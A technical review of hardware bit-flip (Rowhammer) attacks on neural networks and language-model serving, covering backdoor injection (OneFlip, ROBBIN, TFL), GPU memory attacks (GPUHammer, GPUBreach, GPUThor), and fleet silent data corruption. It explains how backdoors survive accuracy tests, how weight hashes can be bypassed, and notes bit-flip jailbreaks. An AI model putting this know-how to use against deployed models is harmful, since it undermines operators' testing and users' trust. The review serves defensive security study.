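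Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, flipped bits in this shared copy while running Qwen3-8B. They ran 150 trials for each of the 16 bit positions in BF16, or 2,400 in all, choosing locations in the cache at random rather than searching for the most damaging bit. In their scenario, the attacker is another customer on the same GPU who can flip any bit of the cache and needs no knowledge of the weights.

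Flipping the lowest bit changed about 20% of the answers that used the shared opening, and flipping the top exponent bit changed 92%. Flipping the top exponent bit usually produced obvious nonsense, but for 13 of the 16 bit positions the text nearly always remained coherent, with small differences such as "Oxygen" where the original had "Helium". Requests with a different opening were unaffected in all 120 trials that included them. The model kept giving altered answers at the same rate over the next 100 requests.

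The researchers had set the model to always pick the most likely next token. When two tokens are almost tied, a change of less than 1% in one number can swap them, and the rest of the text then follows from the new choice. The experiment therefore measured how often answers change, not how often they get worse. Ordinary rounding differences between healthy servers can also swap near-ties. A wrong chemical element is an error in some contexts and harmless in others. The study didn't test whether the flips affect refusals. The vLLM maintainers declined a proposed fix because they didn't consider the attack plausible in current deployments.

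Unlike a corrupted weight, a corrupted cache block affects only users whose prompts share the cached opening, and only until the server discards the block.

### Are larger or quantized models harder to damage?

The papers disagree about whether larger models withstand bit flips better. Yan and colleagues compared models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights and found the larger ones much more resistant. After 5,000 flips, the smallest had an accuracy of 5% and the largest 58%. Guo and colleagues found no such pattern. The 14-billion-weight Qwen3 had more critical bits than the 4-billion one but fewer than the 1.7-billion one. Rakin and colleagues' results were mixed. The attack needed slightly fewer flips against their larger ResNets on ImageNet, but on small pictures in ten categories it generally needed more against the deepest network than against the shallowest.

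These findings mostly concern different questions. A fixed number of flips affects a much smaller share of a larger model, so it makes sense that 5,000 flips do less harm on average to a model with 70 billion weights than to one with 1.5 billion. An attacker needs to find only one very damaging bit, and a larger model has more bits to search. Size probably helps against random faults, but there is little evidence that it helps against chosen ones.

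Results for quantization are similarly split. Low precision almost completely protected Hong and colleagues' digit-recognition network from single flips. But Rakin and colleagues destroyed 8-bit networks with 11 to 17 flips, and they found no clear relation between the number of flips needed and whether the weights had 4, 6 or 8 bits. When Guo and colleagues attacked only the INT8 weights of language models, a single flip was enough in 11 of 14 tests. *SilentStriker* (2025) describes an attack that tries to make a language model's answers wrong while keeping the text natural. It sharply reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems at about 20 flips with INT8 weights and about 40 with a 4-bit format. Lower precision can therefore make an attack harder, but not by much.

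Quantized models also keep a few small arrays of numbers at high precision. Once Guo and colleagues included these arrays in the search, one flip was enough in all 14 tests. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* found that in an 8-bit ResNet-18, a random flip in the high-precision arrays typically lowered accuracy by 75 percentage points, while one in the integer weights typically left it unchanged. The integer weights make up at least 90% of the bits in the six image networks the paper covers, so random flips rarely land anywhere else.

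The same paper introduces CoarseHammer, an attack that exploits this and can use a flip at any bit of the high-precision arrays. The attacker needs to know the model's architecture but none of its weights. In simulations where the attack could place flips freely, it reduced each of ten models, four of them language models, to the level of guessing in at least 81.5% of runs, and the median successful run took no more than 24 flips. Keeping the weights secret is therefore weaker protection than the earlier attacks suggested.

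### The bits that real memory can flip

Nearly all these experiments let the attacker flip any bit, which real memory doesn't allow. *DeepHammer* (2020), which attacked real memory, had to skip every bit that the available cells couldn't flip in the required direction.

Hong and colleagues included part of this constraint in a simulation by using records of which cells flip in 12 real memory set-ups. Their simulated attacker hammered memory without controlling where the flips landed in the program running VGG16. On the most flip-prone memory, 24 of 25 attempts did serious damage. On the memory with the fewest recorded flips, only one attempt succeeded, but it nearly wiped out the network's accuracy with a single flip. Hammering without aiming worked this often because VGG16's floating-point weights contained tens of millions of bits that could cause serious damage if flipped.

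An attack that needs a few specific bits depends much more on how vulnerable the memory is. The CoarseHammer paper considers a very resistant module, in which one bit in every 100 million can be flipped. An attacker who could examine a gigabyte of it would have a 0.26% chance of finding a cell that suits one particular bit. Guo and colleagues found 52 bits in Llama 3.1 8B that are each enough for an attack, which would raise the chance of a match to about 13%. In simulations of such memory, Rakin and colleagues' attack and DeepHammer never reduced an image network's accuracy to chance, while CoarseHammer did so in up to 84% of runs.

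Ordinary memory is much less resistant. The paper cites a survey of 40 DDR4 modules with a median of 33 flippable bits per million. At that rate, a gigabyte would very probably contain a match for almost any chosen bit. The attacker would still have to get the victim's weights loaded so that the chosen bit sits in the matching cell, and get the flip past any error correction. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues attempted this for their language models.

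## Bit flips that add hidden behaviour while test scores stay high

A bit flip that reduces every test score to zero will soon get a model taken out of service. A flip that changes only the answers an attacker cares about is a more serious problem for safety testing, because rerunning the usual tests will give the usual scores. Security researchers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor or Trojan, and the input feature that activates it a trigger. In attacks on image classifiers, the trigger is usually a small patch of pixels that the attacker adds to a picture.

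### Accuracy and attack success rate

Researchers evaluate a backdoored model by its test accuracy and the attack success rate. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (Tol, Islam and colleagues, 2021) defines test accuracy as the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs with the trigger added that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class.

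Suppose a classifier sorts pictures into ten equally common classes, and an attacker wants it to output "bird" whenever a picture contains the trigger. A tester has 10,000 pictures and two copies of the classifier, one of them altered.

| Test | Unaltered copy | Altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures classified correctly | 9,200 | 9,200 |
| Same pictures with the trigger, classified as "bird" | about 1,000 | 9,500 |

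Both copies have an accuracy of 92%, but the attack success rate is 10% for one and 95% for the other. The lower rate is 10% rather than zero because a tenth of the pictures really are birds. The accuracy test doesn't reveal this difference because none of its pictures contains the trigger, and adding more pictures wouldn't help. A colour patch of 10 by 10 pixels has 300 values with 256 levels each, so there are about 10<sup>722</sup> possible patches. Even if the backdoor responds to many near matches, a tester has practically no chance of including one by accident.

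Backdoor research first studied attackers who tamper with the training data. Their backdoor is in the model file, where a tester can look for it. An attacker who uses bit flips adds the backdoor to a running copy of the model after testing, leaving the file unchanged.

### Targeted Bit Trojan and the objection from real memory

Rakin, He and Fan, who created the Bit-Flip Attack, also made the first backdoor of this kind, *TBT* (Targeted Bit Trojan, 2019). They attacked an 8-bit ResNet-18 that sorts the small images in CIFAR-10 into ten classes. They designed a trigger that strongly activates a few of the network's internal features, then retrained a few of the weights connecting those features to the target class. Changing 84 of the network's 88 million bits made it assign 92% of images containing the trigger to that class.

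The same 84 flips also cut accuracy on ordinary inputs from about 92% to 82%, which a tester would notice. A better-concealed version of the attack used 413 flips and kept accuracy at 89%, with a success rate of 93%. Rakin and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could flip the bits after the model had passed its security checks. But they changed the bits in software and relied on earlier Rowhammer research to claim that the attack would work in real memory.

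Tol and colleagues tested that claim and found it far too optimistic. An operating system allocates memory in pages, typically of 4 kilobytes (32,768 bits). An attacker can influence which physical page holds a given page of weights but can't rearrange the bits inside it. If the attack needs several flips in one page of weights, the attacker has to find a physical page with weak cells at all of those positions, each of which flips in the right direction.

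Tol and colleagues calculated that the chance of finding a suitable page in 128 megabytes of memory is close to 100% for one required flip, about 3% for two and 0.003% for three. These odds look too high, because the calculation assumes 34 flippable bits per page and the memory they profiled averaged about 12. Using that average would reduce the 3% to roughly 0.4%.

Targeted Bit Trojan puts all its flips in the last layer. In ResNet-20, a smaller network, that layer fits in a single page of memory. The attack required 44 flips there, but the memory could produce only one of them. With that flip alone, the success rate fell from 95% to under 5%, and accuracy returned to normal. In ResNet-18, the memory could produce only one of the 95 required flips, but that flip still gave a success rate of 48%.

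The team then designed a backdoor that never needs more than one flip per page and spreads the flips across the whole network. In a test on real DDR4 memory, ten flips in ResNet-20 gave the backdoor a 93% success rate and lowered accuracy from 91.8% to 89.0%. Bigger networks were harder to attack, and ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, needed 1,475 flips, which lowered its accuracy by seven points.

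### OneFlip

An attack that needs only one flip avoids the matching problem almost entirely. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) presents one such attack, OneFlip, on image networks with FP32 weights. Across four combinations of network and dataset, one of them with a vision transformer, OneFlip had an average success rate of 99.6% and reduced accuracy by an average of 0.06 percentage points.

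The attack works because the flip and the trigger are each nearly harmless alone. A classifier's last layer scores each class by multiplying features of the picture by weights and adding the results. In the team's illustration, a flip doubles one weight from 0.75 to 1.5. The matching feature is about 0.1 in an ordinary picture, so the flip raises that class's score by only 0.075 and changes almost no decisions. The trigger raises the feature to 10, which then adds 15 to the score for the attacker's class and less to the other classes, whose weights for that feature are smaller. The flipped weight stays below 2, unlike the enormous weights that a top-exponent flip produces.

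Li and colleagues also tested the trigger and the flip separately. On the ten-class task, the trigger alone sent 14% of pictures to the target class, and the flip alone sent 10%, the rate expected by chance. Together, they sent almost 100%.

An ordinary accuracy test would not detect a loss of 0.06 points. If a model is right 90% of the time, chance alone shifts its measured accuracy by about 0.3 points from one sample of 10,000 new images to the next.

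After five more rounds of training changed the model's weights, the attack's average success rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 13%, even though the team let the attacker adapt the flip. The best combination of flip and trigger that the team tried still worked more than 99% of the time, but an attacker who hadn't seen the new weights would have to find it by trial and error.

OneFlip was designed for full-precision weights. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* presents SoleFlip, which also needs only one flip and works on quantized models.

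### Unwanted flips and ROBBIN

Li and colleagues reproduced targeted flips on DDR3 and DDR4 memory, but hammering a page usually flips other weak cells along with the target. An extra flip in an exponent bit can damage the model enough to reveal the attack.

Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, measured how much this matters on three DDR4 modules, one each from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, using two networks, ResNet-20 and VGG-16, trained on CIFAR-10. The share of memory pages with flippable bits ranged from 7% to 61%. On this hardware, they compared OneFlip and the attack by Tol and colleagues with their own method, ROBBIN, which designs the backdoor to account for every flip a page will produce. The table shows the results for VGG-16 with FP32 weights, which was 93.3% accurate before the attacks.

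| Memory module | Pages with flippable bits | OneFlip: accuracy, attack success | ROBBIN: accuracy, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 7.1% | 75.2%, 77.3% | above 85%, above 90% |
| Micron | 36.7% | 52.5%, 85.6% | above 85%, above 90% |
| Samsung | 60.9% | 66.7%, 70.1% | above 85%, above 90% |

OneFlip's backdoor had almost no effect on accuracy in software, but it lowered accuracy by 18 to 41 points on real memory. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to OneFlip, because Roy and colleagues gave every attack the same trigger size and position, while OneFlip normally shapes its own trigger. The attack by Tol and colleagues kept VGG-16's accuracy at about 92% with INT8 weights, but its success rate was only 63%.

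ROBBIN reached a success rate of about 90% on all three modules, with accuracy above 83% in every case. This shows that such backdoors can exist on real memory, at least for small networks. However, most of the altered networks lost between five and eight points of accuracy, many times the variation expected by chance, so an operator who tested the running copy on a few thousand labelled pictures would see the drop. VGG-16 with INT8 weights was the exception, losing only about two points.

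The flips also account for only part of the 90%. ROBBIN's trigger covers about a tenth of the picture, and on ResNet-20 it fooled the unaltered network 62% of the time with INT8 weights and 49% with FP32. On the Micron module, the flips raised these rates to 95% and 90%. An attacker who can put such a patch in front of the camera already has a fairly good attack without flipping any bits. OneFlip's trigger had almost no effect on its own, so OneFlip's success rate is better evidence of a true backdoor.

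Roy and colleagues also tried ROBBIN on an INT8 ResNet-50 with ImageNet. They report a success rate of 97.7% and a fall in accuracy from 88.8% to 84.9%. The initial 88.8% is hard to compare with other work, since Tol and colleagues report 76% for an unaltered ResNet-50 on the same dataset, and the two teams may have measured accuracy differently.

Reloading the model from disk removes both the backdoor and the evidence of it, so an auditor who suspects a problem and loads a fresh copy will examine a clean model.

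*BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026), from the same group, extends the method to models that run on an integrated GPU, which sits on the same chip as the main processor and shares its memory. The group attacked ResNet-20, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 in both INT8 and FP32 on one Intel machine. The average success rate was 88.9%, and average accuracy fell from about 92% to 86%. The attacks used between 70 and 1,701 flips. The attacker has to pause the victim's program at two precise moments, which an operating system normally allows only the user running that program or an administrator to do. A hash of the weights, computed just before inference, exposed the change.

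### Language models that give chosen wrong answers

In a language model, a particular question can trigger a backdoor, so the attacker doesn't need a patch of pixels. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, tried to change a model's answers to two questions, who the first president of the United States was and which mountain is the highest, while leaving everything else alone. The attacker doesn't have to send the model anything afterwards, because any user who asks one of these questions gets the false answer.

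The attack succeeded on all three models tested, with 3 to 14 flips. For example, the attacked Qwen3-8B named William Henry Harrison as the first president and Mount Chimborazo as the highest mountain. The table gives the attacked models' scores on reading comprehension (DROP), school maths (GSM8K) and general knowledge (TriviaQA), first with INT8 weights and then with BF16.

| Model | Flips | DROP | GSM8K | TriviaQA |
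|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13, 14 | 56%, 54% | 65%, 75% | 36%, 37% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4, 3 | 76%, 71% | 81%, 85% | 48%, 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 7, 7 | 62%, 67% | 65%, 68% | 52%, 51% |

These models clearly still work, unlike the ones that score zero after a single damaging flip. Guo and colleagues claim little or no harm to unrelated answers, but the table can't support that because it has no scores for the unaltered models. Scores from other papers can't replace the missing ones. The team's own earlier study reported 62% on school maths for an unaltered Qwen3-8B, well below the altered model's score here, so the test conditions must have differed.

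Another experiment in the paper suggests that the damage to general knowledge is real. Qwen3-8B scored 62% on TriviaQA when the team changed only the answer about the mountain, and 49% when they changed only the answer about the president, which took a single flip. Unless the mountain attack improved the model, that flip lowered its score by at least 13 points on questions that mostly have nothing to do with presidents. An operator who had kept earlier scores would notice the drop.

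The false answer also has to be fairly plausible to the model. The team tried to make Qwen3-8B answer with two invented names, "Sakiko" for the president and "Mount Anon" for the mountain. The attempt took 32 flips instead of 4 and lowered the TriviaQA score to 32%. One variant of the search made Llama give both plausible false answers with only 4 flips, but Llama could then solve none of the maths problems.

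Two questions are too few to estimate how often such an attack would work on a question of the attacker's choice. The hardware test was also limited. The team hammered a desktop computer with 8 gigabytes of DDR3 memory and also tested an 8-gigabyte DDR4 module, but a model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 gigabytes in BF16. They probably confirmed only that the memory could produce the required flips, without attacking a complete model in normal service.

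*TFL* requires the attacker to know all the weights. *Invisible Hands* (Almalky, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker knows only the model's architecture, which many developers publish. The attacker studies a public model with the same architecture to choose which bits to flip, then flips the bits at the same positions in the victim's private version. The team tested six open models with 7 to 13 billion weights and found that the damaging positions stayed the same when a model was adapted to a different task.

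Almalky and colleagues call one version of their attack targeted. It makes the model give the same answer to every prompt, rather than creating a backdoor. On a test with two equally common answers, accuracy would drop to 50%, and any routine check would catch it. As with CoarseHammer, keeping the weights private offers limited protection, but the evidence for this is strongest for companies that adapt a public model. A developer who trains from scratch gets quite different weights, so the damaging positions may well differ too.

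Guo and colleagues note in their review of earlier attacks that researchers have also used bit flips to weaken the trained refusals of open-weight language models.

### How much an attacker needs

Most of the successful tests on real memory used very small networks, such as ResNet-20, which has about 270,000 weights. A model with 70 billion weights is about 260,000 times larger. Nobody in these studies put a backdoor into a large language model on the kind of server companies use and showed that its test scores stayed the same. Large models usually run from GPU memory, where getting Rowhammer to work is a separate problem for the attacker.

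Nearly all the backdoor attacks also require exact knowledge of the weights, so closed models are much safer than open ones. Some attacks need less. *Tossing in the Dark*, by Wang, Tang and colleagues, presents a backdoor attack on image networks that needs only partial knowledge of the model. If an operator adapts or re-quantizes an open model, its weights also change, and the attacker's planned flip may no longer work.

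The attacker's hardest task may be getting onto the same machine as the model and staying there long enough to map its weak memory cells. Tol and colleagues needed 94 minutes to map 128 megabytes; at that rate, 8 gigabytes would take about 100 hours. The map is useless on any other machine, because even memory modules of the same type have different weak cells. Roy and colleagues therefore assume a service that stays on the same hardware for a long time. All the teams used desktop computers, where error-correcting memory is uncommon.

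Li and colleagues judged the practical risk of their attack to be low, because many companies keep their weights secret and an attacker would struggle to share a machine with the model. The first reason doesn't apply to open-weight models, so whether their risk is low depends on who else can run programs on the same hardware.

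## Rowhammer attacks on real processor and GPU memory

Early Rowhammer attacks on neural networks used the main memory of ordinary computers. In *DeepHammer* (2020), Fan Yao, Adnan Siraj Rakin and Deliang Fan tried to ruin a network's accuracy with a sequence of chosen bit flips in real memory. In earlier simulations by Rakin and Fan, about a dozen such flips had made image classifiers no more accurate than random guessing. Real memory was harder to attack because they could use only the flips possible in its weak cells, a limit that also applied to the later backdoor attacks.

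These attacks were weak evidence about the GPUs that serve large models, because until 2025 nobody had shown that Rowhammer worked on a discrete graphics card.

### GPUHammer and the first flips in GPU memory

There were good reasons to expect GPUs to be harder to attack. An attacker has to know which addresses lie in neighbouring rows, and NVIDIA keeps that layout secret even from a machine's administrator. A read from GPU memory takes around 300 nanoseconds, about four times as long as on an ordinary processor, and the memory refreshes its cells more often, so an attacker can read a row fewer times between refreshes. The memory's built-in circuits against Rowhammer are also undocumented.

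Lin and colleagues at the University of Toronto overcame each of these obstacles with GPUHammer. They worked out the memory layout by timing reads, because switching between two rows in the same bank takes longer than reading from different banks. The slow reads mattered less than expected because a GPU runs thousands of threads at once, so many reads can wait in parallel. This parallelism brought the rate close to the theoretical maximum of 500,000 row openings per refresh period, five times what a single thread achieved. Most of the openings went to decoy rows, which occupied the protective circuits.

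With ECC off, the GPUHammer team hammered four of the 384 memory banks on an RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. They found eight bit flips, with at least one in each of the four banks. The attack only just worked, because a row on this card had to open about 12,000 times in one refresh period to flip a bit beside it, and the group's later measurements imply that GPUHammer managed about 17,000.

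Lin and colleagues then used the flips against five image classifiers with FP16 weights: AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet50, DenseNet161 and InceptionV3. The attacker and the victim took turns on the same GPU, and the attacker got the victim's weights placed over a weak memory cell. Flipping the top exponent bit of one weight cut accuracy by 56 to 80 percentage points, depending on the network. The drops varied because the networks had started at different accuracies, between 57% and 80%. Lin and colleagues report on the project's website that all five ended below 1%.

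Eight weak cells give an attacker few options. To do this kind of damage, a cell has to hold a weight's top exponent bit, which is one position in sixteen, and it has to flip from 0 to 1. If the cells were randomly located, the chance that at least one of the eight held a top exponent bit would be about 40%, and the chance that it also flipped in the right direction would be lower. An attacker who found no suitable cell could keep looking, though, since the team had hammered only about 1% of the card's memory.

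### NVIDIA's advice to turn on ECC

The team told NVIDIA about the problem in January 2025. In a security notice that July, NVIDIA confirmed it and recommended turning on ECC. This was sound advice at the time because each flip the team had found was the only one in its block, and ECC repairs single flips. According to *GPUBreach*, the notice indicated that the Ampere, Ada, Hopper and Blackwell generations might all be affected. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* adds that Hopper and Blackwell cards with error correction inside the memory chips turn it on automatically. AMD published a bulletin that also referred users of its GDDR6 cards to ECC.

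Some customers who rented GPUs could not follow the advice to turn on ECC, because only the provider could change the setting. The Toronto group found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. In its later experiments on rented cards, the group had no permission to turn ECC on.

### From a flipped weight to control of the whole machine

A flip in a weight changes only that weight. In April 2026, three teams published attacks that put the same flips to more powerful use: GDDRHammer, which TechSpot attributes to researchers at UNC Chapel Hill and Georgia Tech; GeForge; and GPUBreach, from the Toronto group.

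All three attacks target the page table. The GPU uses this table, which is also stored in GPU memory, to translate the addresses programs use into physical memory locations. A flip in one of the attacker's own entries can make an address point to memory that the attacker isn't supposed to reach. If that address points to another part of the page table, the attacker can edit the translations, and so read or write anything in the GPU's memory.

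This is much worse than GPUHammer for anyone relying on a tested model, because the attacker no longer needs a weak memory cell under every bit worth changing. After one suitable flip in the page table, ordinary write instructions can set any weight to any value. Having to know the weights in advance, which limited nearly all the backdoor attacks, is also less of an obstacle. GPUBreach reports reading a language model's weights out of a running server's GPU memory. The demonstration didn't rewrite those weights, but nothing about the method would have prevented it.

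The team instead altered cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic. While a model runs, the GPU keeps a copy of the library's code in its memory. The team disabled one branch instruction in that copy, a point where the program chooses between two paths. The same five image classifiers fell to about 0.1% accuracy, and their running time changed by less than 7%. The search for the right instruction took less than two hours. Tampering with branches at random had failed to find one that ruined every model, even after 1,000 attempts.

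This attack left all the weights unchanged. A hash of the weights in GPU memory would still have matched the original while the model got nearly every picture wrong. Checking the weights therefore can't, by itself, establish that the running model behaves like the tested one, because the code that multiplies them can change too.

*PrisonBreak* (2025), by Coalson and colleagues, is the result most relevant to safety testing. *GPUBreach* mentions it as earlier work that used GPU Rowhammer to jailbreak language models, meaning to make them answer requests they were trained to refuse. According to its title, *PrisonBreak* uses 25 or fewer targeted bit flips.

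An attacker who controls the GPU may also be able to take control of the host computer. A GPU can read and write the host's main memory directly, and hardware called the IOMMU limits which parts it can reach. GDDRHammer and GeForge take over the host only if the IOMMU is off, which Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes as the default BIOS setting. GPUBreach works even with the IOMMU on, because the GPU can still write to some memory it shares with NVIDIA's driver, and the driver used that data without checking it. The GPUBreach team assumed that the attacker had already learned certain addresses in the operating system by other means.

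Each of these attacks gives the attacker root access, which means full administrator rights. After that, the attacker no longer needs Rowhammer and can do anything that other intruders with root access can do, such as replace the model file, alter the instructions that the operator gives the model, or switch off a program that checks the weights.

| Attack | Published | Flips per gigabyte on an RTX A6000 (ECC off) | What the attacker gained |
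|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 2025 | 16 | Ruined accuracy in five image classifiers |
| GeForge | April 2026 | 18 | Control of the host, if the IOMMU is off |
| GPUBreach | April 2026 | 45 | Control of the host, even with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | April 2026 | 758 | Control of the host, if the IOMMU is off |
| GPUThor | August 2026 | 114,488 | Control of the host, even with ECC on |

Flip counts vary a lot between cards and between attacks. The GeForge attack produced up to 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, according to Positive Technologies' *Rowhammer vs. Nvidia GPUs* (2026).

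### GPUThor

None of the April attacks worked with ECC on, because they caused too few flips for two or three to land in the same protected block. The Toronto group's next attack, GPUThor, caused enough flips by hammering much harder.

To divert the protective circuits, the earlier attacks opened decoy rows about as often as the rows next to their target. Most of this activity was wasted, because only opening the adjacent rows causes bit flips. Attacks on ordinary processor memory already opened the adjacent rows more often than the decoys, but GPUs merge repeated requests for the same row, so simply copying that method opens all the rows about equally often again. Lin and colleagues found a way to keep the requests separate. They also found that the protective circuits act far less often than had been assumed. Together these findings let them open an adjacent row up to 110,000 times per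 refresh period, 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer and about nine times the number needed for a flip.

They tested four NVIDIA Ampere workstation cards with GDDR6 memory, spending a day on each of four banks per card. These are the results with ECC off. The last two columns give the number of 16-byte blocks, each holding eight 16-bit weights.

| Card | Flips found in four banks | Flips per gigabyte | Blocks with two flips | Blocks with three flips |
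|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 18,192 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 18,756 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 94,389 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 57,247 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 |

The simulated attacks on language models assumed that an attacker could flip any chosen bit. GPUThor's results make that assumption seem less far-fetched. GPUHammer found about one flippable bit in 540 million on the A6000, so finding a cell to match a particular bit would have been nearly impossible. GPUThor found about 8 to 44 flippable bits per million, and the upper end is comparable to ordinary DDR4 memory.

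Only some of these cells are useful for attacking weights. More than half the flips turned a 1 into a 0, but making a typical weight huge requires turning its top exponent bit from 0 to 1. If the flips are spread evenly over bit positions, fewer than 3,600 per gigabyte on the A6000 could do this to a 16-bit weight, which is still far more than an attacker needs.

The extra flips also save time. Lin and colleagues ran the GPUBreach takeover from scratch with both hammering methods. On the A6000, it took 21.9 hours with GPUHammer's method and 1.1 minutes with GPUThor's. Finding one flip in a suitable place took most of the 21.9 hours.

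### Getting past error correction

The group could turn on ECC only on the A6000, the one card it owned. The results released in August came from one memory bank. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000 to Gain Host Root Access* (2026) reports that a day of hammering in that bank produced 11 detected uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption. A later version of the paper extended the test to four banks and reported 94 detected errors and still only one silent corruption.

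The silent error occurred because three bits flipped in the same block, and three flips can produce the same SECDED check result as one. The A6000 therefore flipped a fourth bit that had been correct, logged a corrected error, and continued running the program. The position of the fourth bit depends only on the positions of the other three, so an attacker who knows those three can predict it.

NVIDIA doesn't publish its error-correcting code. The group inferred from the errors that 8 check bits protect each block of 128 data bits, but a SECDED code needs at least 9 check bits for 128 data bits. Either the layout differs from what the group inferred, or the code is slightly weaker than SECDED and some pairs of flips can also go undetected.

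Attackers can also exploit errors that the A6000 detects but can't repair. Programs on the GPU keep running for about 10 milliseconds after detection and can use the corrupted data, while a takeover needs less than one millisecond. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were in positions suitable for the attack. This attack gives root access only if the IOMMU is off, whereas the one using silent corruption gave root access with it on. Both took about four days to prepare and under two minutes to run.

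An attacker who only wants to disrupt service has an easier job. The A6000 had about one detected error an hour, and each forced a reset. If a cloud provider needs around 20 minutes to restore a machine, the card would be out of service almost a quarter of the time. Within 18 hours, the A6000 had also collected enough errors in one bank to flag itself as defective.

Silent errors matter most for a model's weights, because a detected error leads to a reload. One case in four banks is too few to estimate well how common silent errors are. Scaled to all 384 banks, it is statistically compatible with anywhere from about 2 to 500 vulnerable places on the card. Hitting a chosen weight directly with ECC on therefore looks very difficult. Root access on the host is the more plausible route, since it survives the crash and would let the attacker change the weights while the model reloads.

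Press accounts of GPUThor differ on what it achieved. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) says it gives root access on all four cards with ECC on, but the group demonstrated this only on the A6000. Kaspersky's *GPUThor: another server attack attempt through the GPU* (2026) says the researchers never managed to run code of their choice, but the GPUThor paper reports root access on the host with ECC on.

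### NVIDIA's second notice and the attack code

NVIDIA published new guidance on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web. OSG's summary says the guidance advises operators to use ECC and the IOMMU together, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review who shares their GPUs. NVIDIA also recommends its data-centre products for customers who need more assurance. No driver update can fully fix the problem because the fault is in the memory chips. ECC, the main remedy in the 2025 notice, is now one of several protections.

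Lin and colleagues planned to release GPUThor's code on 15 November 2026, the opening day of the conference where they were to present it. The code for GPUHammer and GPUBreach was already public. Public code makes it easier for others to check the results on more cards and to attack the cards known to be vulnerable.

### What an attacker needs

All of these attacks require the attacker to run a program on the victim's GPU. Sending prompts to a model isn't enough. The attacker needs only ordinary permission to run GPU code, which cloud services give to strangers when they let customers take turns on one card. On a card with a single user, the program could arrive inside a downloaded software package. The Next Web also lists AI agents that run code in a sandbox as a possible source of such a program.

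Researchers have demonstrated Rowhammer flips in only one type of GPU memory, GDDR6, and not in every card that uses it. Lin and colleagues tried GPUThor on several other GDDR6 cards, including NVIDIA's A10 and L4, and found no flips. TechSpot reports that GDDRHammer affects Ada-generation cards, but GPUThor caused no flips on any Ada card that Lin's group tested. The two groups may have used memory chips from different manufacturers, or one of the accounts may be wrong.

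*GPUBreach* reports that its attack works when programs run side by side on a GPU through NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service. The attack remains untested on Multi-Instance GPU, which divides a card into separate hardware partitions, and under confidential computing, which aims to protect a customer's data even from the cloud provider.

All the teams whose methods are described here in detail attacked their own machines or rented cards, not outside victims. In its accuracy tests, the Toronto group attacked image classifiers that are small by today's standards.

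### HBM in data-centre GPUs

The largest models mostly run on data-centre GPUs with HBM, and nobody has publicly demonstrated a Rowhammer flip on one of these in normal operation. GPUHammer found none on an A100, and GPUThor found none on an A30, which uses HBM2. According to The Next Web, NVIDIA says the same hammering produced none on cards with HBM2e, a faster version of HBM2.

These failures are limited evidence of safety. GPUHammer's method produced only eight flips on the A6000, while a better method later produced more than 57,000 in four banks of the same model of card. GPUHammer's method could therefore easily miss a weakness in memory that is somewhat harder to flip. The GPUThor test on the A30 used the better method but covered only one gigabyte of one card.

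Laboratory tests on bare HBM2 chips suggest instead that the memory is vulnerable. On GDDR6, GPUThor opened rows over five times as often as was needed to flip a bit in those chips. If an attacker could reach a similar rate on an A30, bits in its memory would probably flip. The more likely obstacle is the protective circuitry, which may work differently in HBM. Lin and colleagues mention this possibility but don't rule out that the memory is less vulnerable.

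According to the GPUThor paper, detected errors disrupt the A100 and later GPUs less, but these GPUs still rely on ECC of SECDED strength. Three flips in one block would get through on those GPUs as well, but nobody has shown that an attacker can cause them there. The Next Web relays a broader claim that GPUThor's takeover can still work on the A100.

The newer H100 GPU uses HBM3 memory with error correction inside the chips, which probably hides single flips from attackers and researchers. But researchers have defeated similar protection in DDR5, the current main memory of ordinary computers, by causing several flips at once.

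## Silent data corruption recorded in large computing fleets

The silent data corruption that operators of large computing fleets report is accidental. Most of the cases they have traced come from defective processors that make calculation errors, which error-correcting memory can't catch. Between 2021 and 2023, Meta, Google and Alibaba reported that engineers could no longer safely assume that a processor which passed its factory tests would either calculate correctly or visibly fail.

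### Defective processors at Meta, Google and Alibaba

In *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), Dixit and colleagues at Meta described an application that kept losing files. Before decompressing a file, the application calculated its size and skipped the file if the size was zero. One core of one processor sometimes miscalculated a power in that step. For 1.1<sup>53</sup>, which is about 156, it returned 0. The application then skipped intact files without reporting an error, and according to Meta (2025), engineers saw only missing rows in the output. Tracing a fault like this can take months. Meta's engineers ran a large library of tests on hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of defective processors.

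Hochschild, Govindaraju and colleagues (2021) reported the same problem at Google in *Cores that don't count*. They found a few defective cores, which they called "mercurial", per several thousand machines. Each defect could be tied to one component of the processor, so a small change to a program could greatly alter how often a core failed. Google's automatic detector was finding such cores at a slowly rising rate, but the team didn't know whether the actual rate of defective cores had changed.

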